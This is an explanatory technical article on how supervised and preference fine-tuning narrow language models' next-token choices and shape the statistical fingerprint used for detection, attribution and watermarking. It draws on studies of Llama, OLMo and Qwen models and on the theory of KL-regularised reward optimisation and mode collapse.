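# How preference fine-tuning changes the statistical fingerprint of language model outputs

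## Language models, preference fine-tuning and the fingerprint of a text

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers first pretrain the network to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it from the web. They then adjust it to follow instructions and give the sort of answers people want, a phase called post-training. Post-training usually includes preference fine-tuning, which trains the network on judgements that one answer is better than another.

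Preference fine-tuning changes the statistics of a model's text. The model's answers to the same question may vary less, its phrasing and layout may become recognisable, and its probabilities may match the facts less well. These regularities form a statistical fingerprint that software can sometimes use to tell machine text from human text, or one model's text from another's. It is harder to tell how much of the fingerprint comes from preference fine-tuning, because a model goes through several kinds of training in sequence.

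### How a model produces text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but in *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

Given the words "So long and thanks for", the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, with a four-word vocabulary, *all* gets 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To write, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities,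 appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. A model that only predicts the next token therefore also defines a distribution over complete texts, and small changes in token probabilities compound. If training raises the probability of each token in a fifty-token text from 0.8 to 0.9, the whole text becomes about 360 times as likely.

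Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options. Suppose only two tokens are possible, *yes* and *no*. If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two options allow. It falls to 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.08 at 0.99 and 0.01, and to zero when one token is certain. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 2, 1.38 and 1.06 for the first three distributions. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, apply the same idea to whole outputs and call it the branching factor.

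Software can reshape the distribution before sampling from it. It divides every logit by the temperature, τ, and then applies the softmax. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a high one flattens the distribution. The probabilities below are Jurafsky and Martin's for the four-word example, and the entropies are calculated from their logits.

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
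|---|---|---|---|---|
| *all* | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| *the* | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| *your* | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| *that* | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.28 | 1.34 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produces generic and repetitive text, and the same text every time. Sampling from the unaltered distribution lets in odd tokens. Although each one is improbable, there are so many that one turns up often enough to spoil a sentence. To avoid both problems, developers commonly adjust the temperature or exclude the least probable tokens. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, such as 90%.

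Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Training changes the logits and can reorder the tokens, so users generally cannot undo the effects of tuning by raising the temperature. Some services also don't let users set the temperature. Barolo notes that GPT-5 has no temperature setting and lets users set the amount of reasoning effort instead.

### From base model to aligned model

In pretraining, the network reads text and, at each position, gives a probability distribution for the next token. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average negative log probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues an instruction as it would any other text. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure of this kind, in which a GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced a second request, to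 explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how a base model and an aligned model, meaning one that has been through post-training, continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then adds that Jeb Bush was governor of Florida, that an executive order concerned faith-based organisations, that plant breeders had certain rights, and that 2009 began on a Thursday. The aligned model, Tülu 3 405B, replies "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. Both models name the right president, but they assign high probability to different continuations. Tülu 3 went through several kinds of post-training, so the example cannot show which of them caused the difference.

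Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict each response token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. According to Barolo, InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators. Modern systems often use millions of examples, many of them machine-written. SFT can already narrow a model's output, because the model learns to imitate a curated set of polished answers, which is much less varied than the writing on the web.

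Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between responses instead of ideal answers. A typical record contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, as judged by a person or another language model. The chosen response need not be good. In one record that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the user asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, given that tomatoes are fruits. The rejected response is "Yes", while the chosen one expresses uncertainty and then falsely claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles smoothies. Such data still seem to help as long as the chosen response is the better of the two, but the model learns a ranking from them, and raters can base that ranking on style as easily as on accuracy.

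In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these comparisons. It is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much raters would like the response. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Since the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, developers also penalise drift from the starting point. The usual objective is to maximise

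E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model at the start of training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and the constant β sets how strongly the expression penalises this movement. The distribution that maximises the expression is the starting distribution reweighted by reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Lambert groups RLHF, DPO and related methods as preference fine-tuning, and holds that this stage is largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify, whereas SFT mainly teaches format. This is a practitioner's generalisation, which measurements of each stage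 can test.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of the standard stages. The model receives a reward when a program verifies that its response is correct, such as the answer to a mathematical problem, and nobody judges which of two answers reads better. RLVR can still affect form, because developers also use it to enforce checkable constraints such as a minimum number of sentences or the presence of a keyword.

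Fine-tuning takes a small share of the total computation, at least in the cases with published figures. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, Lambert gives 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning and 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, and adds that reinforcement learning's share has been growing since.

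The small share suggests that post-training may merely select among things a base model can already do. *LIMA* proposed this as the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. Lambert rejects the hypothesis as a general account, arguing that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on a wide range of tests. The dispute is mostly about capability. The idea that post-training only selects is less contentious for the fingerprint, because making some existing formats far more probable than others is enough to change the statistics of a model's outputs.

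### The fingerprint and its parts

The fingerprint is a property of the distribution over texts, not of any single text. A human could have written almost any paragraph that a model writes, but the model would write it more or less often. An observer with one text must guess its source from a single draw, so longer texts and larger samples provide more evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, describe such fingerprints as intrinsic and unintended regularities, which may lie in vocabulary, syntax or the numerical representations that other networks compute from the text.

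Researchers can measure three parts of the fingerprint: diversity, style and calibration. Diversity is how much a model's outputs vary, and entropy is one measure of it. It is visible mainly across repeated answers. If a model responds to ninety of a hundred requests for a joke with the same joke, each copy may look human-written, and only the full set reveals that a model wrote them. Style is how often particular words, constructions and layouts appear, such as the headed lists that many chatbots often use, and it can be visible in a single long text.

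Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration error measures the gap between the probabilities and the frequencies. It can't be measured from a text alone, because the measurement requires the correct answers and either the model's probabilities or its stated confidence. Calibration is part of the fingerprint because it is a property of the model's distribution, but it is of little use for tracing a document.

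### Detection, attribution and watermarking

Detection is the task of determining whether a human or a machine wrote a text, and attribution is the task of identifying which model, model family or company produced it. Both rely on regularities that no one deliberately added to the text. A classifier trained on samples from each candidate source may learn to separate them, but the regularities change with the prompt and the sampling settings, and rewriting can obscure them. Liu and colleagues therefore advise treating attribution as probabilistic evidence, not cryptographic proof.

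Watermarking plants a signal in a text as it is generated. The provider's software uses a secret key to steer the choice of tokens, typically towards a pseudorandom subset of the vocabulary. Anyone who holds the key can later test whether a text contains more of the favoured tokens than chance would produce. Because the signal has to be added during generation, the method cannot identify text from a model whose operator did not take part. Steering also requires more than one plausible token, so it is harder when the next-token distribution has low entropy.

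Detectors and watermark tests usually return a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the test wrongly labels as machine-written. The false-negative rate is the share of machine texts that it misses. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a false-positive rate that is too high to be usable at the threshold in use. Even a rate of 1% means ten false accusations per thousand human essays. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of true positives a method catches at a fixed maximum false-positive rate.

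### What a comparison can attribute to tuning

Many studies of machine style compare human writing only with the output of aligned models. The differences they find may be real, and a detector can use them whatever their origin. But they could come from the pretraining corpus, the prompt, the sampling settings, SFT, preference fine-tuning or RLVR, and this kind of comparison cannot separate the effects of each.

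Comparing a base model with its own tuned version makes the effect of tuning easier to isolate. An early example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which compares InstructGPT models with GPT-3 models of the same architecture that were not fine-tuned on human data. To study style, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, took openings of human texts from five domains, including news articles and college essays, and had a base model and its aligned counterpart continue each one. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Because the two continuations share an opening, domain and model family and are similar in length, the differences between them are mostly due to post-training.

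The design also has weaknesses, because base models are sensitive to the format of the prompt. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which covers 120 pairs of base and aligned models, reports that base models put about 90% of their probability on the tokens for the available decisions when the prompt ended in a structured pattern to complete, but less than 10% when researchers replaced the pattern with looser wording. An unsuitable prompt can therefore make a base model look more erratic than it is, but if researchers give each model the format that suits it best, the prompts no longer match.

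The base model may also be an imperfect baseline. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may include the output of other language models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it. If a base model has already learned chatbot style from its training data, comparing it with its tuned version will probably understate how much post-training would change a model trained only on human text.

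Comparing a base model with its aligned version also measures post-training as a whole. Separating the effect of preference fine-tuning from that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage. Some developers publish these. Barolo points to Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which is available both as a base model and after SFT. Even a full series of checkpoints only shows how preference fine-tuning affects a model that SFT has already changed. The same preference data might have a different effect if applied directly to a base model.

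## How alignment narrows the next-token choices of Llama models

Post-training leaves a language model with fewer plausible ways to continue a text. Yang and colleagues found that base models in Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, typically had two to five times as many plausible next tokens as their aligned versions. They suggest this is because alignment mostly steers a model onto predictable paths that the base model already contained. The narrowing is well established for the models they tested, but the evidence for their explanation is mixed.

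### The branching factor

A model that writes token by token moves through a tree that forks at every token. Most branches are so improbable that the model almost never takes them. The branching factor is the effective number of branches that remain at each fork, averaged over the text:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's whole output for a given prompt, computed with natural logarithms, and N is the length of the output in tokens, so H / N is the average entropy per token.

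If a model always chooses among four equally likely tokens, its branching factor is 4. If it always chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its branching factor is about 1.38. Over ten tokens, the first model has about a million effective paths and the second about 26. The second model could write 1,024 different texts, but most are very unlikely.

The branching factor is an average, so it does not show where in the text the choices occur. A model that chooses twice between two equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 2. So does a model that first chooses among four equally likely tokens and then has only one possible token.

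A model can write too many different texts to list, so Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position and averaged the results. This takes too much memory for long outputs, so for those they averaged the negative log probabilities of the sampled tokens. The substitution works because the expected negative log probability of a sampled token equals the entropy at that position. A single token's negative log probability can be well above or below the entropy, but these errors average to zero and are uncorrelated across positions, so their mean shrinks as the text gets longer. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimate settled within about 20 tokens.

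Fifty samples still miss some rare continuations, which makes the estimates too low. Ratios between a base model and its aligned version are more reliable than the absolute values, partly because both models split text into tokens the same way.

### Base and aligned versions compared

The main comparison covered Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, wrote on a topic while avoiding banned words, wrote stories from 11 human-written plots, and continued news articles and strings of random tokens. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.9.

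The gap was usually widest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could be about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its aligned version. At those rates, the first five tokens would allow about 250,000 effective paths in the base model and between two and three in the aligned one. Alignment had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. When the researchers varied one factor at a time, alignment accounted for roughly 80% or more of the combined effect. Extra information in the prompt did not always narrow the output, and longer lists of banned words widened it.

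The size of the gap depends on the model and the conditions. The gap also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and in two sizes of OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, though it was smaller in OLMo-2. For Llama, the gap nearly vanished when the models answered science questions at a temperature of 0.6 with worked examples in the prompt. The branching factor was then 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its aligned version. Over 100 tokens, that difference would still give the base model about ten times as many effective paths, but this is far below the headline ratio. All these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones have gone through more reinforcement learning.

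The Llama results can't show how much of the narrowing comes from preference fine-tuning, because Meta did not release checkpoints from between the training stages. OLMo-2 does have such checkpoints, and on the story task neither supervised fine-tuning nor DPO was consistently the main cause of the narrowing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%.

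Top-p sampling also affects the measurement because it removes the least probable tokens before the entropy calculation. Base models usually give these tokens more probability than aligned models do, so the entropy gap between the full distributions is probably larger than the measured gap.

The prompt format, by contrast, probably widens the measured gap. Only the aligned models received their official chat templates, which surround the user's request with special markers. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five tuned models with and without their templates and found more varied answers without them on most tasks. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories, removing the template doubled the average difference in meaning between its answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. Next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens was also higher without the template. Some of the narrowing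 in Llama may therefore appear only when the template is present.

The template has this effect because the model learned to associate it with assistant-style answers during post-training, so the effect still comes from tuning. Tuning also has effects without the template. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests models on drawing random samples from a distribution named in the prompt. The paper adds the weight changes from instruction tuning to a Qwen2.5 base model in steps, using the base model's prompt format throughout. The distortion in the samples grew steadily with the size of the change.

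### Why decoding settings matter less

Temperature and top-p have little effect when one token already has nearly all the probability. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the first probability by about six percentage points. If the probabilities start at 0.99 and 0.01, the same change raises the first by less than one point.

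Yang and colleagues tested the consequences on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, prompting the models to reason step by step. The table compares accuracy at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 with accuracy at temperature 1 and no top-p limit. The last model in the table learned from the outputs of DeepSeek R1 to write long chains of reasoning.

| Model | Usual settings | Most random settings | Relative drop |
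|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

Each aligned model lost less accuracy than its base version, as expected from its low branching factor. But the smaller Instruct model still lost a fifth of its accuracy, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter base model, so the claim that decoding settings barely matter for aligned models is too general. Accuracy also measures narrowing only indirectly, because an aligned model might sample just as many odd tokens as its base version but recover from them better.

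Yun and colleagues found that a higher temperature increased the diversity of tuned models' output, but much less with the chat template than without it. Because tuned models have fewer plausible tokens to choose from, their text is also harder to watermark.

### The decline along a text

Both aligned and base models become more predictable as they write. In most tasks, their branching factor fell as the output got longer. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, which gave the models no topic.

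To find out why the branching factor declines, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again in both base and aligned models. The decline therefore seems to be a general result of predicting each token from a growing amount of the model's own output. Alignment lowers the branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

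Random tokens are both meaningless and foreign to the model, and these two properties may have different effects. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares a model's entropy after its own text with its entropy after text from another source. Foreign text raised the aligned model's entropy in every subject area, but it lowered the base model's entropy, perhaps because it narrowed the range of plausible continuations.

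Surprising information can widen a model's next-token choices in more realistic settings. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the model directed a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package. Telling the model that a cart was blocking the corridor and the robot's grip was unstable raised the branching factor, compared with telling it that all was going to plan. The effect was smallest in the most heavily aligned models.

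The decline has exceptions. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), entropy was higher at the beginning and end of a response. Length can still distort comparisons, because longer answers include more of the predictable later tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore compared reasoning models with ordinary aligned models at equal lengths on MMLU and found that the reasoning models had lower branching factors at every length.

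### Did the base model already contain the narrow paths?

Yang and colleagues suggest that base models already contain highly predictable continuations, and that alignment makes the words leading into them, such as "Sure", more probable. If this is right, giving a base model an assistant-style opening should make its output much more predictable.

In a test of this idea, the base model Llama-3-70B responded to a set of instructions. Whenever its most probable token had a low probability, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word, and the base model continued from there. Most of these words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor then fell rapidly. It also fell on MMLU questions, though more slowly. The drop is unlikely to be due to superior knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is much smaller than the base model.

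The experiment shows that a few words can narrow a base model's output without changing its weights. It is weaker evidence that alignment works the same way. The helper intervened where the base model was most uncertain, so the procedure itself removed some of the points where the output could vary most. An equally definite opening in another style, such as the first words of an encyclopaedia entry, might narrow the continuation just as much.

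An earlier token-by-token comparison was a forerunner of the hypothesis. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the aligned model Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 queries, always taking its most probable token. At each position they gave the base model the same query and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. Many of the others were stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. In one answer about dog breeds, the base model ranked the key word "Chihuahua" first.

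These figures make the two models look more alike than they are when they write independently, because the base model was given the aligned model's text at every step. In a 200-token answer, a 7.8% share comes to about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and the base model's own answer might have diverged at any of them. Rankings also don't reflect changes in confidence. If training raises the top token's probability from 0.4 to 0.95, the ranking stays the same, but the branching factor falls sharply. Lin and colleagues also tracked probabilities and found that the models' distributions differed most at the start and became more similar later.

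Later work on RLVR supports the idea that a few choices can redirect a whole answer. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by two RLVR methods, SimpleRL and DAPO. The next-token distributions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and 83% for DAPO. Where they differed clearly, the trained model's top token was usually among the base model's top three. The team then had the base model write answers while replacing fewer than 4% of its tokens with tokens from the SimpleRL model. This raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from about 8% to 25%, which matched the SimpleRL model.

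But RLVR uses no preference judgements, and supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions in the same study. DAPO also overturned some of the base model's confident predictions. The finding fits the selection hypothesis but does not show that supervised or preference fine-tuning works the same way.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines how models choose numbers. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the answers in every pair of models, but the preferred number varied between tuned models, and the base model's answers did not indicate which number it would be. The tuning appears to have created the preference. The path already existed in the weak sense that the base model could have produced the same number, but a single number has no long continuation for an opening word to lead into.

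*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-trained models predicted human behaviour less well than their base models in almost every direct comparison. Greater determinism could account for part of this, because human choices are noisy, but the researchers doubt that it is the whole explanation. If training had only sharpened the distribution, the most probable answer would be unchanged and should match human answers at least as often as before.

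Reasoning models also depart from the pattern that Lin and colleagues found. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared the top choices of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with those of much smaller base and instruction-tuned models. The rate of disagreement fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then climbed back to about 0.3 and stayed there, so a longer context did not remove the difference. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, since a small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. The difference was still largely stylistic, as many of the disagreements involved words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences.

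The superficial alignment hypothesis is disputed partly because it is vague. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make it measurable by using the length of the shortest program that gets a model to perform a task well. Pretrained models could perform strongly, but this could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs were enough. On this account, the base model already had the abilities, and post-training made them easier to reach. Post-training could likewise make predictable paths already in the base model easier to reach, but the experiments measured task performance, not the spread of outputs.

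In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by humans or by AI. Simple classifiers could read the correct answer from the models' internal states, but the models' own answers were poor, and post-training made them worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning and depended on the network's early layers. Post-training left the information about the texts largely intact but changed how the models used it well before the final step of choosing a word.

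## Why optimising for preferences concentrates probability

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why preference fine-tuning narrows a model's output. One is that the training objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. The other is that the people who judge answers prefer familiar text, so the model learns to give the most familiar answer. The explanations are compatible, since the objective would amplify any bias in the judgements. The evidence for the first explanation is stronger, because models also converge on a few answers in experiments without human raters.

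### The distribution that training aims for

RLHF and DPO both maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, π_ref. For any prompt, exactly one distribution over answers achieves the maximum:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. The KL divergence of a distribution π from π\* is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log π(y) − log π\*(y). Substituting the formula for π\* gives

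KL(π ‖ π\*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

and rearranging gives

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*. Training moves the model towards this fixed target, which depends on the reward, the reference model and β.

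Z cancels when one compares two answers, a and b:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

### When the target is narrow

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to argue that a perfectly trained model would often give answers with little variety. Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, and one of them earns 0.1 more reward. The table shows how much more likely that answer is in the target.

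| β | Ratio of probabilities | Share left for the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | practically zero |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for β. The strength of the penalty depends on the size of β relative to the differences in reward, so the same β can be a weak penalty with one reward model and a strong one with another.

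This case matters most for preference fine-tuning because a reward model gives almost every answer a different score. If two equally good jokes score 2.3 and 2.4 because of a quirk in the reward model, a weak penalty makes the second joke nearly certain.

In RLVR, by contrast, all correct answers usually earn the same reward. The exponential term is then 1, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one correct answer is a hundred times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also a hundred times as likely under the target. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse, although the imbalance existed before RLVR training. Equal rewards explain why an ideally trained model would not widen its range of correct answers, but not why that range would shrink.

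The usual penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the answers of the model in training. A forward KL divergence averages over the answers of the reference model instead. Textbooks often say that reverse KL picks out one peak of a distribution and forward KL covers them all. That is true when one fits something too simple, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks. A language model can represent many peaks, so GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the rule does not carry over. With a forward penalty, the target becomes

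π\*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward and the best-scoring answers take nearly all the probability. Answers with equal rewards again keep their original ratio.

Other papers do blame the direction of the divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) criticises the field's reliance on reverse KL in RLVR, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on a single peak. The disagreement arises partly because the papers study different changes. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a forward KL penalty for leaving the reference model, whereas *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a target distribution from sampled answers and approximates the forward divergence from that target. GX-Chen and colleagues also assume that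 the model reaches its target, and the direction can matter a great deal when it can't.

### Rewards that make good answers equally likely

If the target is the problem, changing the rewards should help. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good answer and find the good answer in each batch that the reference model considers most probable. Call it z. They then replace the reward of every good answer y with

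r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Answers that were rarer in the reference model get a larger bonus. Putting this reward into the formula for π\* cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer has the same probability, π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β) / Z.

In one test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to reply with a random choice of 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With the new rewards, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still followed the required format.

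Rescaling the rewards had a less clear benefit for open-ended requests. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model, then counted how many functionally distinct answers it gave to creative questions. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after ordinary training, and 4.14 or 4.62 with rescaled rewards, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the 4.62 stands out. A measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192 with ordinary training, and rescaling did not restore it. In drug-design tasks, rescaling raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules by 4% to 13%.

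### Non-zero probability is not coverage

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write subtly flawed reasoning steps and another to catch them, with a KL penalty in both objectives. They argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse because it gives every possible action a non-zero probability.

Any answer that is possible in the reference model is also possible in the target, because an exponential is never zero. But with β at 0.01 in the table above, the lower-scoring answer has a probability of about one in 22,000, so it has less than a 0.5% chance of appearing in a hundred answers. With β at 0.001, a model that had produced a billion answers a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have given it.

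A strong enough penalty can preserve variety, as the 27% share at a β of 0.1 shows. Juneja and colleagues also add an entropy bonus, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that small entropy bonuses produce the same exponential gap.

### Drift during training

In the test with 1 and 2, most collapsed runs settled on 1 and the rest on 2. A single target can't explain both results, so something in the training process must also concentrate probability.

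Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a possible mechanism. A model samples common answers more often, so training reinforces them more often. For idealised training on expected reward alone, they derive

d/dt log(p_a / p_b) = p_a · A_a − p_b · A_b

where p is an answer's current probability and A is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.2. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.8 and each correct answer beats it by 0.2. The right side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the more common answer pulls ahead although both are equally good.

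Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call the resulting collapse inevitable, because their derivation leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the reference and stops the drift at π\*. The drift also weakens as wrong answers disappear, because a correct answer then scores barely above the average. But if β is tiny or developers drop the penalty, as some now do in RLVR, little opposes the drift.

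Their remedy is to divide each answer's reward by its share of the sampled answers, which cancels the advantage of being common. They tested this with Gemma-3 4B Instruct on puzzles whose valid answers can all be listed. The baseline was GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Both versions included a KL penalty.

| Puzzle | Valid answers found with GRPO | With rescaled rewards |
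|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The comparison does not include the model before training, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed. It does show that much better coverage was possible with the same number of samples.

Another obstacle Dymetman identifies is that a model may be unable to represent its target. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. An extremely small penalty breaks the tie in favour of variety. In one of Dymetman's examples, a base model gives three valid answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two invalid answers 0.25 each. As β approaches zero, the target removes the invalid answers and doubles the valid ones to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

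Matching those proportions requires coordinated choices throughout a text, whereas repeating one valid answer is easy. Dymetman illustrates the difference with three-token sequences built from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, but the model has access only to the previous token, so it cannot check the first token when it generates the last. With β at 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. The ideal target gives the other six valid sequences a combined probability of about 49%.

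The same tiny model could have covered the valid sequences more evenly, but the version that did so best, measured by forward KL, produced a valid sequence only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. Dymetman also found that a model able to represent the target still collapsed when training started from the base model with a small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse, so the result depends on where training starts as well as on the objective.

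### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to the preference data. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the equivalent tendency in preference data typicality bias. They measure how typical a text is by its probability under a base model, and assume that the reward has two main parts:

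r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

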